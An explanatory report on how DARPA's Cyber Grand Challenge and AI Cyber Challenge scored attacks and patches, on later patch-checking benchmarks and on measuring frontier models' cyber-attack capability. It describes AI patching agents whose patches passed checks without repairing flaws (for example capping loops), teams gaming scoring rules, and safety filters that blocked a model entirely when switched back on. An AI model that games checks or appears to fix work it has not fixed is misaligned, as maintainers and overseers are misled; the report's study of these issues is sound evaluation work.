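Shellphish reached this total by assuming that once an attack on a program had worked against any team, it would have worked against the idle machine in every later round. A more lenient count of DARPA's released data, which treats a program as breached only in rounds when an attack on it succeeded, gives the idle machine 258,500 points, which is also third place.

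Both totals could be too high, because teams may have held back attacks that no longer worked against their patched rivals but would have worked against an idle team. Shellphish thinks this was probably rare, because Mayhem left most of its programs unpatched and so remained a target.

The idle machine's score mostly reflects how few attacks succeeded. Counting each program once for every round it was in play gives a total of 1,422 over the 96 rounds. At 200 points each, an idle machine that nobody ever breached would have earned 284,400, more than the winner, Mayhem, did. All seven machines would have earned that total if none of them had done anything.

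Patching everything could have worked. The totals for the idle machine imply that rivals would have breached it on roughly 260 to 290 of those 1,422 occasions, or more than three rounds per program on average. An early patch had to prevent more than two breached rounds to gain more points than it lost. A machine that replaced all 82 programs once with perfect patches could have scored almost 268,000 without attacking anyone, or slightly less if rivals struck before its patches were running. Early patching did badly partly because many real patches were slow, broken or incomplete.

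Price and colleagues suggest that running the challenge authors' proofs in the final would have given teams more reason to defend their programs. It would also have removed most of the reward for doing nothing. If an author's proof had hit every original program in every round, the idle machine would have earned only 142,200 points. The designers had left these proofs out because replacement programs would soon defeat them, but an idle machine would have kept running the original programs.

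### How competitors worked around the scoring

The designers wanted machines to find and correct the specific mistake in a program. They expected the performance penalty to encourage this, since a small correction usually reduces performance less than general hardening does. The penalty did not have that effect, largely because the programs were so small. Some used so few pages of memory that adding one more could reduce availability to zero.

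The organisers had tried to soften this by padding every program with a PDF file and a routine that read through it at the start. The padding raised the program's baseline resource use, so a small addition would count as a smaller percentage. But the programs did not need the padding to work, and teams discovered that they could remove it. They put the time and memory they saved into general defences, and many replacement programs still used fewer resources than the originals.

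DARPA never told the teams whether the final's programs would contain the padding, so Shoshitaishvili and colleagues had to build tools that worked with or without it. They thought the padding was a deliberate test of whether a machine could safely remove it to improve performance.

One team also used its attacks to slow its rivals down. After scoring, its proofs kept the victim's processor busy, which could reduce the availability of every program on the same computer. The caps on attacks did not prevent this, because it required no extra attacks. It was also hard for a victim to trace, because the programs that lost points could be different from the one under attack. The designers never measured whether it changed anyone's score.

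Generic attacks, such as random guesses at the secret bytes, could help the attacker even when they failed. Rivals had to take time to analyse the traffic, which could also hide a real attack. Shellphish attacked as early and as often as it could. The only reason it saw to hold back was that a victim might copy the attack and use it, and Shellphish could not reliably tell when that had happened.

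The rule that gave rivals a copy of every replacement also had unexpected results. The designers hoped that machines would use the copies to find new flaws introduced by patches. Instead, one team used them to spread its decoy flaw, and Mechanical Phish's replacements contained features meant to disrupt rivals' analysis tools. One of these features froze the organisers' system for visualising the game.

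Apart from the decoys and the slowing attacks, these strategies mostly followed from what the formula measured. Removing the padding made the programs faster, and patching less often kept them running. The designers had wanted those results to come from better analysis of flaws, but they had no direct measure of that analysis.

### The designers' lessons

Price and colleagues advise organisers to look for ways to exploit their own scoring rule before competitors do. They suggest calculating the score for imaginary teams that do nothing, only defend, only attack, or do both. Their own exercises of this kind led to the qualifier's zero score and the penalty for replacing a program.

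The organisers knew that an idle machine would score in the final, since the formula DARPA published in 2014 gave it 1 or 2 points a round. But its rank depended on how many programs the other machines would break, and nobody knew that number. Organisers who repeat the exercise should therefore try several success rates. At the 70% Shellphish expected, an idle machine would have looked much less attractive than it did with 20 of 82 programs broken.

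The designers' second recommendation is to make measurements repeatable, so that running a round again with the same inputs gives the same scores. This took a great deal of work. They generated all random numbers from a known seed and tried to limit variation caused by the network and by the order in which the computer ran its tasks. Where too much variation remained, they changed the scoring formula to reduce its effect.

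Shellphish found signs that some random variation remained in the availability scores. In a program's first round, every team had to run the same original copy, so availability should have been equal. Yet the team averages ranged from 0.9824 for Shellphish to 0.9985 for CSDS. Availability multiplied the rest of the score, so Shellphish calculated that swapping the luckiest and unluckiest teams' figures could have closed a 3.2% gap in total score. That is more than the 2.9% gap between second and third place, though the winner would not have changed.

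Luck may not be the explanation, because three teams were probably overloading their own computers, which then slowed down new programs as well. Shellphish noticed that when it patched one program in round 39, the measured performance of all its other patched programs fell sharply for two rounds. Mechanical Phish withdrew every patch in response. DeepRed and CodeJitsu reported similar trouble, and the three teams had the lowest first-round averages.

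Price and colleagues describe what looks like the same problem and call it self-inflicted. But a machine could not easily identify the responsible program from its scores, and it could withdraw patches that worked.

The designers also regret keeping the details of their measurements secret, because the practice events left some teams with a wrong idea of what counted. Trail of Bits shows what this could cost. It measured its own patches and concluded that memory was the main problem, so it reduced memory use at the expense of processor time. The official figures were the reverse of what it expected:

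| Median increase after patching | Trail of Bits' own measurement of its worst method | Official measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | 33% | 76% |
| Memory | 69% | 28% |

By its own measurements, the firm would have scored 106 points and finished second. The firm was partly to blame, because its patching didn't fully work until after the second practice event, when it could no longer check its figures against DARPA's. But DARPA was also slow to explain its method, which counted the time a program spent running its own code and excluded time spent in the operating system. It published this on 22 May 2015, twelve days before the qualifier.

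The finalists had more chances to practise, but the sessions were unannounced, lasted about half an hour on average and covered only five rounds. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues accept that secrecy makes sense when people can adapt during the event. Nobody could adapt during the final, so a machine built on a wrong guess about the penalties had to play with that guess all day.

The last piece of advice is to avoid scoring by wall-clock time. Many programs finished so quickly that a small delay in the network or the operating system looked like a large loss of performance. The designers instead tried counting the processor cycles that the filtering device used, but the counts varied too much on Linux. They got repeatable clock times only after moving the whole infrastructure to FreeBSD and carefully tuning it.

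The designers had included clock time because they expected teams to shift work onto the filters, where it would not count towards the programs' own processor time. Most teams avoided filters, and some told the designers afterwards that they could not predict the penalty and didn't want to risk it. The few filters that teams used were very simple and mostly cut off connections that seemed to be trying to read the secret data.

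## How the AI Cyber Challenge scored findings and patches

AIxCC systems earned points only by submitting something useful, so one that did nothing would have scored zero, whereas in the CGC it would have come third. The organisers valued each submission by how much it would help the maintainers of an open-source project.

### What each submission was worth

A system could submit four kinds of work for points:

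| Submission | What a maintainer gets | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | Evidence that a flaw is real | 2 |
| Patch | A repair | 6 |
| Verdict on a bug report | An opinion on whether the report is right | 1 |
| Bundle | A statement of which proof, patch and report concern the same flaw | 7, or a loss if wrong |

A patch earned three times as many points as a proof of a vulnerability because a proof still leaves the maintainer to fix the problem. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode about the contest, Carney said that many people were already working on automated discovery and that the gap was in patching. Verdicts earned the fewest points, partly because the organisers considered them somewhat subjective.

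A team that correctly bundled a proof of a vulnerability with its patch earned half the pair's combined value, up to 4 points. Correctly linking both to one of the organisers' bug reports added 3 points. If any link was wrong, the team lost points instead of gaining them. Zhang and colleagues put the largest possible loss at 7 points, but DARPA's scoring guide removed the 3-point bonus when any link was wrong, which limits the loss to 4.

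Most losses were much smaller than that. A patch that didn't work had no value, so a bundle containing one lost only half the value of its proof, at most 1 point. The seven systems submitted 99 bundles, and eight were wrong. Seven of those failed because of a bad patch, and the other linked things that did not belong together.

Bundles were meant to reward systems for working out how their findings were related. Most systems hardly had to do this, because they usually wrote a patch in response to a particular proof and so already knew that the two belonged together. In practice, bundles gave extra points for a patch that came with a proof. A system could earn up to 12 points for a planted flaw with no bug report, only 2 of them for finding it. Bundles supplied about a quarter of all the points in the final.

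A patch's score did not depend on its length or on how much it slowed the program. Trail of Bits scored with a one-line patch and with one of more than 300 lines, which a maintainer would need far longer to review. DARPA considered recognising patches that barely slowed a program, but without awarding points for them. In the CGC, a slow patch could lose a machine more points than the flaw it fixed.

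### Time and accuracy

Proofs, patches and verdicts lost value as time passed. The organisers multiplied their points by

time factor = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

which falls from 1 at the start to 0.5 at the deadline. For a proof or a patch, the total time was the 6 or 12 hours allowed for the challenge. For a verdict, the clock started when the organisers sent the bug report.

Suppose a system submits a proof and a patch exactly halfway through a challenge, when the factor is 0.75, and links them correctly:

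- proof: 2 × 0.75 = 1.5
- patch: 6 × 0.75 = 4.5
- bundle: 0.5 × (1.5 + 4.5) = 3

The total is 9 points. The organisers then multiplied the total for each challenge by

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of the system's counted submissions in that challenge that were accurate. The proof, patch and bundle in the example are three accurate submissions. If the system also made three inaccurate ones, r is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.9375 and the score falls from 9 to 8.44.

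A second valid proof of the same flaw earned nothing but did not reduce accuracy, since extra proofs are useful for testing patches. The same was true of a patch that compiled but failed the project's own tests, because developers routinely revise a patch after such a failure. Proofs that did not reproduce a crash counted as inaccurate, as did patches that fixed nothing or repeated an earlier repair.

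The fourth power makes the multiplier lenient at first and severe later. The same 9 points would shrink as follows:

| Inaccurate submissions | Accuracy | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.996 | 8.96 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.938 | 8.44 |
| 10 | 23% | 0.650 | 5.85 |
| 30 | 9% | 0.317 | 2.85 |

One mistake lowers this system's score by about 0.04 points, while a correct patch for another flaw adds at least 3, even at the deadline. An extra patch would therefore be worth submitting even with only a 2% chance of being right.

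DARPA intended the multiplier to cancel any gain from brute force, but a small gain remained. The multiplier applied to each challenge separately, so a system that had earned nothing in a challenge could guess without losing points. If it submitted 100 patches at the deadline and one was right, it earned about 4% of 3 points, or 0.12. DARPA also banned attempts to exploit the scoring and kept the right to audit submissions.

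Team Atlanta could have submitted patches for flaws it had not proved, but decided not to after much debate and tests on its own benchmark. It credits Theori with three correct patches of this kind. Under the scoring formula, a few such attempts would barely have lowered Team Atlanta's score, so its caution probably wasn't necessary, although it did no visible harm.

### How Theori lost second place

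Carney's award ceremony slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, list each team's points before the multiplier was applied, so those points are slightly higher than the category scores that Zhang and colleagues published.

| Team | Proofs | Patches | Verdicts | Bundles | Sum | Accuracy | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | 393.2 | 91% | 392.8 |
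| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | 220.0 | 89% | 219.4 |
| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | 227.0 | 44% | 210.7 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | 167.2 | 54% | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 136.0 | 95% | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 105.4 | 89% | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 43% | 9.6 |

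Before the multiplier was applied, Theori was 7 points ahead of Trail of Bits. The multiplier reduced Theori's score by 16.3 points, and it finished 8.7 points behind, a difference of $1.5 million in prize money. The day after the result, before seeing the data, Trail of Bits guessed that the penalty had changed the order. Both systems had stopped working partway through, so the order might have been different if either had kept running.

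A team's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its penalty because the organisers calculated the multiplier separately for each challenge. Team Atlanta applied the formula to Theori's overall rate of 44.4% and got a multiplier of about 0.90, which would have taken nearly 22 points off Theori's score. Theori lost less than that. FuzzingBrain was more accurate overall, and the same shortcut predicts a loss of about 8 points, but it lost 13.5. Zhang and colleagues found that both teams submitted their invalid patches in bursts, on one or two challenges. A burst reduces a team's score more in a challenge where its system has earned many points than in one where it has earned few.

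The table also shows how much the scoring favoured patches. 42-b3yond-6ug earned 22 more points than Shellphish for proofs but finished behind it because its patch submission was broken.

### Seventy planted flaws or 63

At the award ceremony, DARPA announced that the seven systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA later changed the total to 63, which raised the rates to 86% and 68%. The September podcast still used 70.

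In its correction, DARPA said only that a further review had arrived at 63. The first total probably included flaws from the five unscored challenges, which had no harnesses. Carney's slides list 70 flaws in 53 challenges from 28 software projects, while Zhang and colleagues count 63 flaws in the 48 scored challenges, from 24 projects. The five unscored challenges account for the four missing projects (one used OpenSSL, which also appeared in a scored challenge), so they may account for the seven missing flaws too. If so, 63 is the fairer base, because a system could not prove a flaw that no harness reached.

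The corrected announcement still misstates the patch rate as 68% of the flaws that teams identified. Teams patched 43 flaws, which is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of the 54 they found.

In the 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%). They patched 68% of the flaws they found, compared with 80% a year later, so most of the improvement came from finding more flaws. The two events are only roughly comparable because the semifinal used different challenges, drawn from just five projects, and a system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had proved itself.

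These rates combine every team's results, and no single system did nearly as well. Trail of Bits, which placed second, found 28 flaws and patched 19.

DARPA's reported average cost of about $152 per successful task needs more caution. A task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict or a bundle. Total spending on computing and language models was $359,000, which at $152 each would mean about 2,360 successes. But the scores allow for at most about 700 scoring submissions, since each scoring proof earned at least 1 point, each patch at least 3 and each verdict at least half a point. DARPA may have counted duplicate proofs, such as Lacrosse's 1,200 for one flaw, which could be valid but earned no extra points.

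The average cost per scoring submission was at least $500. A maintainer would probably care more about the cost per patch. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 on its 19 patches, or about $2,100 each, including the cost of searching for the flaws. That may still be cheap compared with an expert's time, but it is far more than $152. None of these figures include the two years of work spent building the systems.

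### Testing a patch against every team's proofs

In the semifinal, the organisers had tested each patch against a single proof, from the same system. This held back systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them, and it also made for a weak test. In the final, a system could submit a patch for any flaw, and the organisers tested it in four steps:

1. They applied the patch to the project's source code.
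2. They rebuilt the project and its harness.
3. They ran the project's tests, which could include tests the organisers had written and the systems had not seen.
4. After the deadline, they ran every valid proof of the flaw, from all seven teams and from the challenge's authors.

A patch had to stop every proof of the flaw it was meant to fix. DARPA's guide gives the example of a flaw with five proofs, one each from teams A and D, two from team B and one from the challenge's authors. If team A's patch stopped only its own proof, it would score no points and count as inaccurate. Trail of Bits expected this rule to push systems towards repairing the cause of a flaw instead of filtering out one crashing input. The rule also let teams hurt each other indirectly, since one team's proof could defeat another's patch and lower that team's accuracy.

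If a system submitted overlapping patches, the organisers credited the smallest set that covered all the flaws the system had fixed, and preferred specific patches to broad ones. Any patch outside that set counted as inaccurate. A patch that fixed several flaws still earned the points for only one, so 42-b3yond-6ug earned no extra points for its "super patches", which each fixed two or more flaws.

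DARPA also banned patches that only hid the problem. Its example was a program that released the same memory twice, which a system might "repair" by removing every instruction that released memory. DARPA called such patches "Superman" defences. It also barred systems from evading the monitoring code that detected the failure. General hardening had helped several CGC machines, but in AIxCC it could lead to disqualification.

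The test had two weaknesses. First, its strength depended on how many proofs the teams happened to find. If only one team could prove a flaw, there might be just two proofs to test patches with, so patches for the hardest flaws to find probably got the weakest testing. Second, every proof targeted the original program. No team saw a rival's patch, so none could look for a way around it. The 2015 CGC qualifier had the same limitation, but machines in the 2016 final could attack their rivals' replacement programs.

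### Patches that passed the tests but failed review

Nobody can tell from tests alone how many accepted patches are wrong, so Zhang and colleagues added human review when they tried two simpler patching agents on the 63 planted flaws. The agents were Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a small security agent that was also part of Team Atlanta's system. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and received a working proof and a crash report for each flaw. After automatic checks that the patched program compiled, withstood the proof and passed its functional tests, two people independently reviewed the patches.

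| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed every automatic check | No correct patch after human review | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 | 37.7% |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 | 45.6% |

The bad patches went wrong in two main ways. Some stopped the crash without repairing the flaw. For endless loops, for example, the agents often capped the number of repetitions without fixing the loop. Others stopped the crash but changed what the program did. A patch for an image library produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures, and a patch for a file-compression library rewrote links in an archive that it should only have checked. The projects' tests didn't cover either of these changes.

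Members of three finalist teams co-wrote the study with staff of Kudu Dynamics, which helped run the contest. The finalists had an interest in showing that simpler agents fell short of their systems, and this could have biased the review because deciding whether a patch repairs the real cause takes judgement. Two things lessen this concern: the study used two reviewers, and MultiRetrieval, the agent with the worse failure rate, came from the winning system. It would still be better if people with no stake in the contest repeated the review.

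The competing systems also produced bad patches, mostly at lower rates. Zhang and colleagues give patch accuracies of 83.8% for Team Atlanta and 79.2% for Trail of Bits. They attribute Shellphish's 100% accuracy to strict filtering and to the particular flaws it patched. Theori and FuzzingBrain had accuracies of 31.7% and 23.3%, but their bursts of invalid submissions seem to have included many duplicates, so those figures reflect more than the quality of the patches.

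These results suggest that the figure of 43 patched flaws may be too high, but not by how much. The contest's testing was tougher than the study's automatic checks because it used every team's proofs, but it still could not detect a wrong colour that no test checked for. DARPA had reserved the right to review patches by hand after the round but has not said how many it rejected that way.

Review on this scale is also slow. The two agents' patches cost $341 in language-model use, and checking them by hand took two person-weeks.

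### How newer tests check a patch

Many tests of AI-written patches still rely on a single proof. *SEC-bench*, a set of 300 past flaws, accepts a patch if the program compiles and the original proof no longer causes a crash. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) uses a slightly stricter test, in which the proof must fail after the patch and work again once the patch is removed. All 23 patches in its small trial passed. According to the paper, this does not measure whether the patches are correct or whether maintainers would accept them.

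In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much testing a patch against a single proof misses. They gave 11 agents 213 past flaws in C and C++ programs, with a proof of each. They then used fuzzing to generate more inputs that triggered the same failure, typically dozens per flaw, and a patch had to prevent the failure on all of them. They also ran the project's tests and compared the patched program's output on harmless inputs with that of a version they had repaired themselves.

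| Agent | Stops the original proof | Stops all the proofs | Preserves behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
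| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

The last three are the prize-winning AIxCC systems, which Shen and colleagues ran with 2026 models. Among the three leading agents, about 40% of the patches that stopped the original proof failed another check. Reviewers in the AIxCC study rejected a similar share of Claude Code's patches, although the models in that study were more than a year older.

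The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws in which the mistake lies away from where the program crashes, and agents tend to patch where the crash happens. In one older flaw in the programming language mruby, for example, the compiler produced bad instructions and the program crashed later while running them. An agent added a check where the program crashed, but the compiler still produced bad instructions. Agents would probably do better on an ordinary mix of flaws.

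Checking only the original proof can also rank agents in the wrong order. GPT-5, running in the open-source agent OpenHands, stopped 96.2% of the original proofs but fully solved only 42.3% of the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash, in the same agent, stopped fewer of the proofs (77.9%) but fully solved more of the tasks (44.1%).

*P2Patch* (2026) uses an approach closer to the 2016 final. Once a patch passes, an AI attacker looks for another way to trigger the same flaw, and the system has to repair any gap the attacker finds. In 41% of runs across 101 known flaws, the attacker got past patches that had already passed. This approach doesn't depend on the proofs rival teams submit, but a patch may still be incomplete even if the attacker finds nothing.

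Better automatic tests reduce the need for human review without removing it. When Shen and colleagues inspected patches that had passed all their checks, about 7% of those from Codex and from Atlantis still left part of the flaw in place. *Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that about 12% of security patches written by people were defective, with 7% failing to fix the flaw fully and 5% introducing a new one. The defect rates for agents and people come from different kinds of review, so they don't show that the agents' accepted patches are safer.

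*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but too laborious for the number of flaws waiting to be fixed. Shen and colleagues' most useful check is also hard to use outside a benchmark, because it needs a correctly repaired program for comparison, which a maintainer with a new flaw doesn't have. The maintainer can compare the patched program with the vulnerable one, but that comparison can't show whether a change in behaviour is accidental or required for a correct repair.

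## What a score says about capability

A score from a hacking test can show which system did best, how well a system did under particular conditions, and what it could do at most, but these can differ widely. In the AIxCC final, Trail of Bits' system came second even though it stopped working partway through, so nobody knows how many flaws it could have found.

DARPA mainly needed a ranking so that it could award prizes. A developer deciding whether to release a frontier model needs to know the most the model can do, because attackers may have more time, money or skill than the testers had. A score gives only a lower limit on the model's ability, because a model that fails a test might have succeeded with more time or different tools.

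### How far ordinary methods went in the AI Cyber Challenge

In the laboratory tests by Zhang and colleagues, plain parallel fuzzing, which runs many copies of a fuzzer that share their useful inputs, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Of the two simple patching agents, MultiRetrieval correctly repaired 31 flaws and Claude Code repaired 33. Together they repaired 36 different flaws.

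These methods had easier conditions than the finalists. They got three tries at each flaw, and the patching agents were given a working proof. The fuzzer also ran only on harnesses that led to a planted flaw, while the competing systems faced as many as 55 harnesses in one project and did not know which ones mattered. But the fuzzing took only 8,906 processor-hours in total, which about 62 processor cores could have supplied over the length of the final.

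Judging by the final scores, a reliable system using only such methods would plausibly have finished in the top three, although Zhang and colleagues never built one. Trail of Bits came second after finding 28 flaws and patching 19, so a basic system could have competed with Trail of Bits while falling well short of the laboratory figures. The basic system might also have earned points for some of the defective patches that human reviewers rejected, because the contest relied mostly on automatic checks.

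The order in which the challenges came out also gives reason to doubt that the ranking measured advanced technique. The organisers deliberately made most of the flaws in Wireshark and shadowsocks easy for a fuzzer to find, in order to test patching and the recognition of duplicates. They released these challenges from the third phase onwards, just as Team Atlanta's closest rivals were breaking down. Much of Team Atlanta's winning lead therefore came from a period when finding a flaw often took no special skill.

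Advanced techniques still made a difference. The finalists proved flaws that fuzzing had missed and patched 16 that neither simple agent could repair. But judging by their combined totals, the finalists together failed to prove two of the 34 flaws that the fuzzer could reach and to patch nine of the 36 that the simple agents could repair. Zhang and colleagues attribute the missing patches to missing proofs, too many jobs at once and breakdowns.

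The Java challenges allow a fairer comparison of technique because nearly all of them came out while most systems were still running. Theori scored 31.6 points for Java proofs, FuzzingBrain 29.7 and Team Atlanta 27.0, though Team Atlanta would probably have scored more if its system had worked on the poi library. Theori may well have been the best at finding Java flaws, while the overall ranking mainly shows that Team Atlanta built the system that kept working for six days.

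### What testers asked of models in 2026

Each task in ExploitGym, the benchmark from the July break-in, starts with an input that triggers a real past flaw, which is where an AIxCC proof ends. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) drew 520 of its 898 tasks from ordinary programs, 193 from the Linux kernel and 185 from V8. Each model had two hours and one attempt per task, and the paper did not compare the models with people. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the most tasks, 157, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120.

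Those totals leave out many successful attacks because they count only those that used the flaw named in the task. Counting every captured flag, Mythos Preview had 226 and GPT-5.5 had 210. Some agents found a more useful flaw nearby, and a few decided that the named flaw was useless and searched for another. The lower totals are the right measure of skill at exploiting a particular flaw. The higher totals are a better guide to the most a model could do, although some agents may have remembered flaws from old versions of the software.

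GPT-6 Astra has since reached 42.4%, or about 381 tasks, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI may have used different limits, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier results. The highest achievable score is unknown, because some of the flaws probably can't be turned into an attack. OpenAI once counted 198 tasks that no model had solved. If all 198 are impossible, Astra has solved about 54% of the rest.

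AISI uses both short tasks and larger simulated networks. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each short task, and has timed experts on more than a third of them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* converts the results into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then solved all six of the longest tasks, which would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt.

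Models may use up to 100 million tokens on the simulated networks. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of runs.

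| Simulated network | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

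Ten or twelve runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Twelve successes out of twelve are consistent with a true rate as low as about 78%. Mythos Preview's increase from three completed attacks to six could be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence that it had improved.

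CAISI has used smaller public benchmarks, including Cybench and CVE-Bench, which have 40 tasks each. Irregular's FrontierCyber is closer to what a real attacker faces, because its challenges involve reaching goals on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges Irregular labelled easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the top level, Elite. It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty.

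### From scores to capability thresholds

Some developers use results like these to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a High threshold for cyber capability and a Critical one above it. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help
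- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that its next model was Critical. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that GPT-6 Astra was Critical.

Neither condition includes a score, a budget or a number of attempts, so somebody has to judge how many systems are "many" and how well protected they must be. In expert-led tests, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both. But Irregular wrote that the abilities it saw did not extend to fully hardened targets. AISI later said that the Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating.

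OpenAI's conclusion is still reasonable. The threshold concerns the most a model can do, so it depends on the model's best results, and a failure on Irregular's Elite challenges doesn't cancel a success against a hardened browser. OpenAI had also begun to add restrictions in August, when it only suspected that the model was Critical. Acting on suspicion suits a safety decision, but a contest has to award prizes for demonstrated results.

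### Too little elicitation

Testers can underestimate a model by stopping it too soon. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models on two simulated networks, found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase in the limit added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker could get these gains by spending more money, without any extra skill.

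A tight time limit can also hide how much better one model is than another. Wang and colleagues let two models work on each ExploitGym task for up to six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the usual two-hour limit.

AISI knows that its limit of 2.5 million tokens makes models look weaker than they are, but it keeps the limit to compare new models with old ones. Without it, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. The limit makes sense for tracking progress under fixed conditions, but the resulting horizon doesn't measure the most a model can do.

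A model's score also depends on its effort and instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 ExploitGym tasks, while Opus 4.6 solved 15. Opus 4.7 often decided a flaw was not exploitable and gave up, spending an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. A prompt telling it to keep trying might have produced a different score. Wang and colleagues also gave the models no specialist tools for finding or exploiting flaws. Across all their experiments, including the longer runs, models solved 239 different tasks, 82 more than the best model solved with one two-hour attempt at each task.

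Readers often can't tell how hard the testers tried to draw out a model's capabilities. Angulo and colleagues had two people check a set of model reports and evaluation papers, and found that only 13% gave the elicitation budget. The two checkers often disagreed about how to classify a document, so the figure is approximate.

Even with prize money at stake, teams did not always get the most out of their systems. Team Atlanta used 87% of its cloud-computing budget and 59% of its language-model credit, more than any other finalist, while Lacrosse used only 8% of its computing budget. Some systems may have had nothing useful left to try, but those that broke down could not spend what remained of their budgets.

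### Refusals and safety filters

A model may decline a task that it could do. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 refused 36 times and GLM-5.1 23 times. Wang and colleagues used special access programmes that switch off the developers' safety filters, but a model can still refuse because of its training.

The filters themselves have a much larger effect. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks without them and none when Wang and colleagues turned them back on. The filters blocked the model before it had used any tools in 88.2% of cases, and it made no progress towards an attack in the others.

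The test with filters shows what an ordinary customer is likely to get from the released model. The test without them shows what someone might get by defeating the filters, and what the company's own staff might get if they run the model without them. OpenAI reports that, in tests of attempts to get round safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra did not refuse about one request in twelve, although other safeguards may catch some of those.

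CGC machines had no language model that could refuse a task. The AIxCC systems relied on commercial models, but their work was mostly defensive, and the teams had three rehearsals to notice refusals and change a prompt or a model.

### Answers seen in training

A model that has read a solution during training may repeat it without having the skill the test is meant to measure. OpenAI suspected this when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, so it made a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed in summer 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze. The difference doesn't show exactly how much Astra had memorised, because the new flaws may also have been harder. But 39% is probably the better guide to how Astra would do with an unfamiliar flaw.

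Angulo and colleagues describe five ways in which information about an answer can reach a model, and keeping the test questions private blocks only one of them, the questions appearing in the training data. The model may also have been trained on the source for a question, such as a public report on a flaw. If a test asks for a prediction, the training data may include the outcome. A new question may follow such a familiar pattern that the model needs little reasoning to answer it. Finally, the model may find the answer during the test, as GPT-5 did when CAISI tested it on Cybench.

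The AIxCC organisers altered old flaws before planting them, which kept models from simply recalling an answer. But a model that had seen hundreds of similar flaws may have recognised the pattern easily. A few of the planted flaws were back doors labelled "flag", as in a contest for people, and a system could repair them by deleting the labelled code. A model might also have remembered the original source code of a well-known project and noticed what the organisers had changed.

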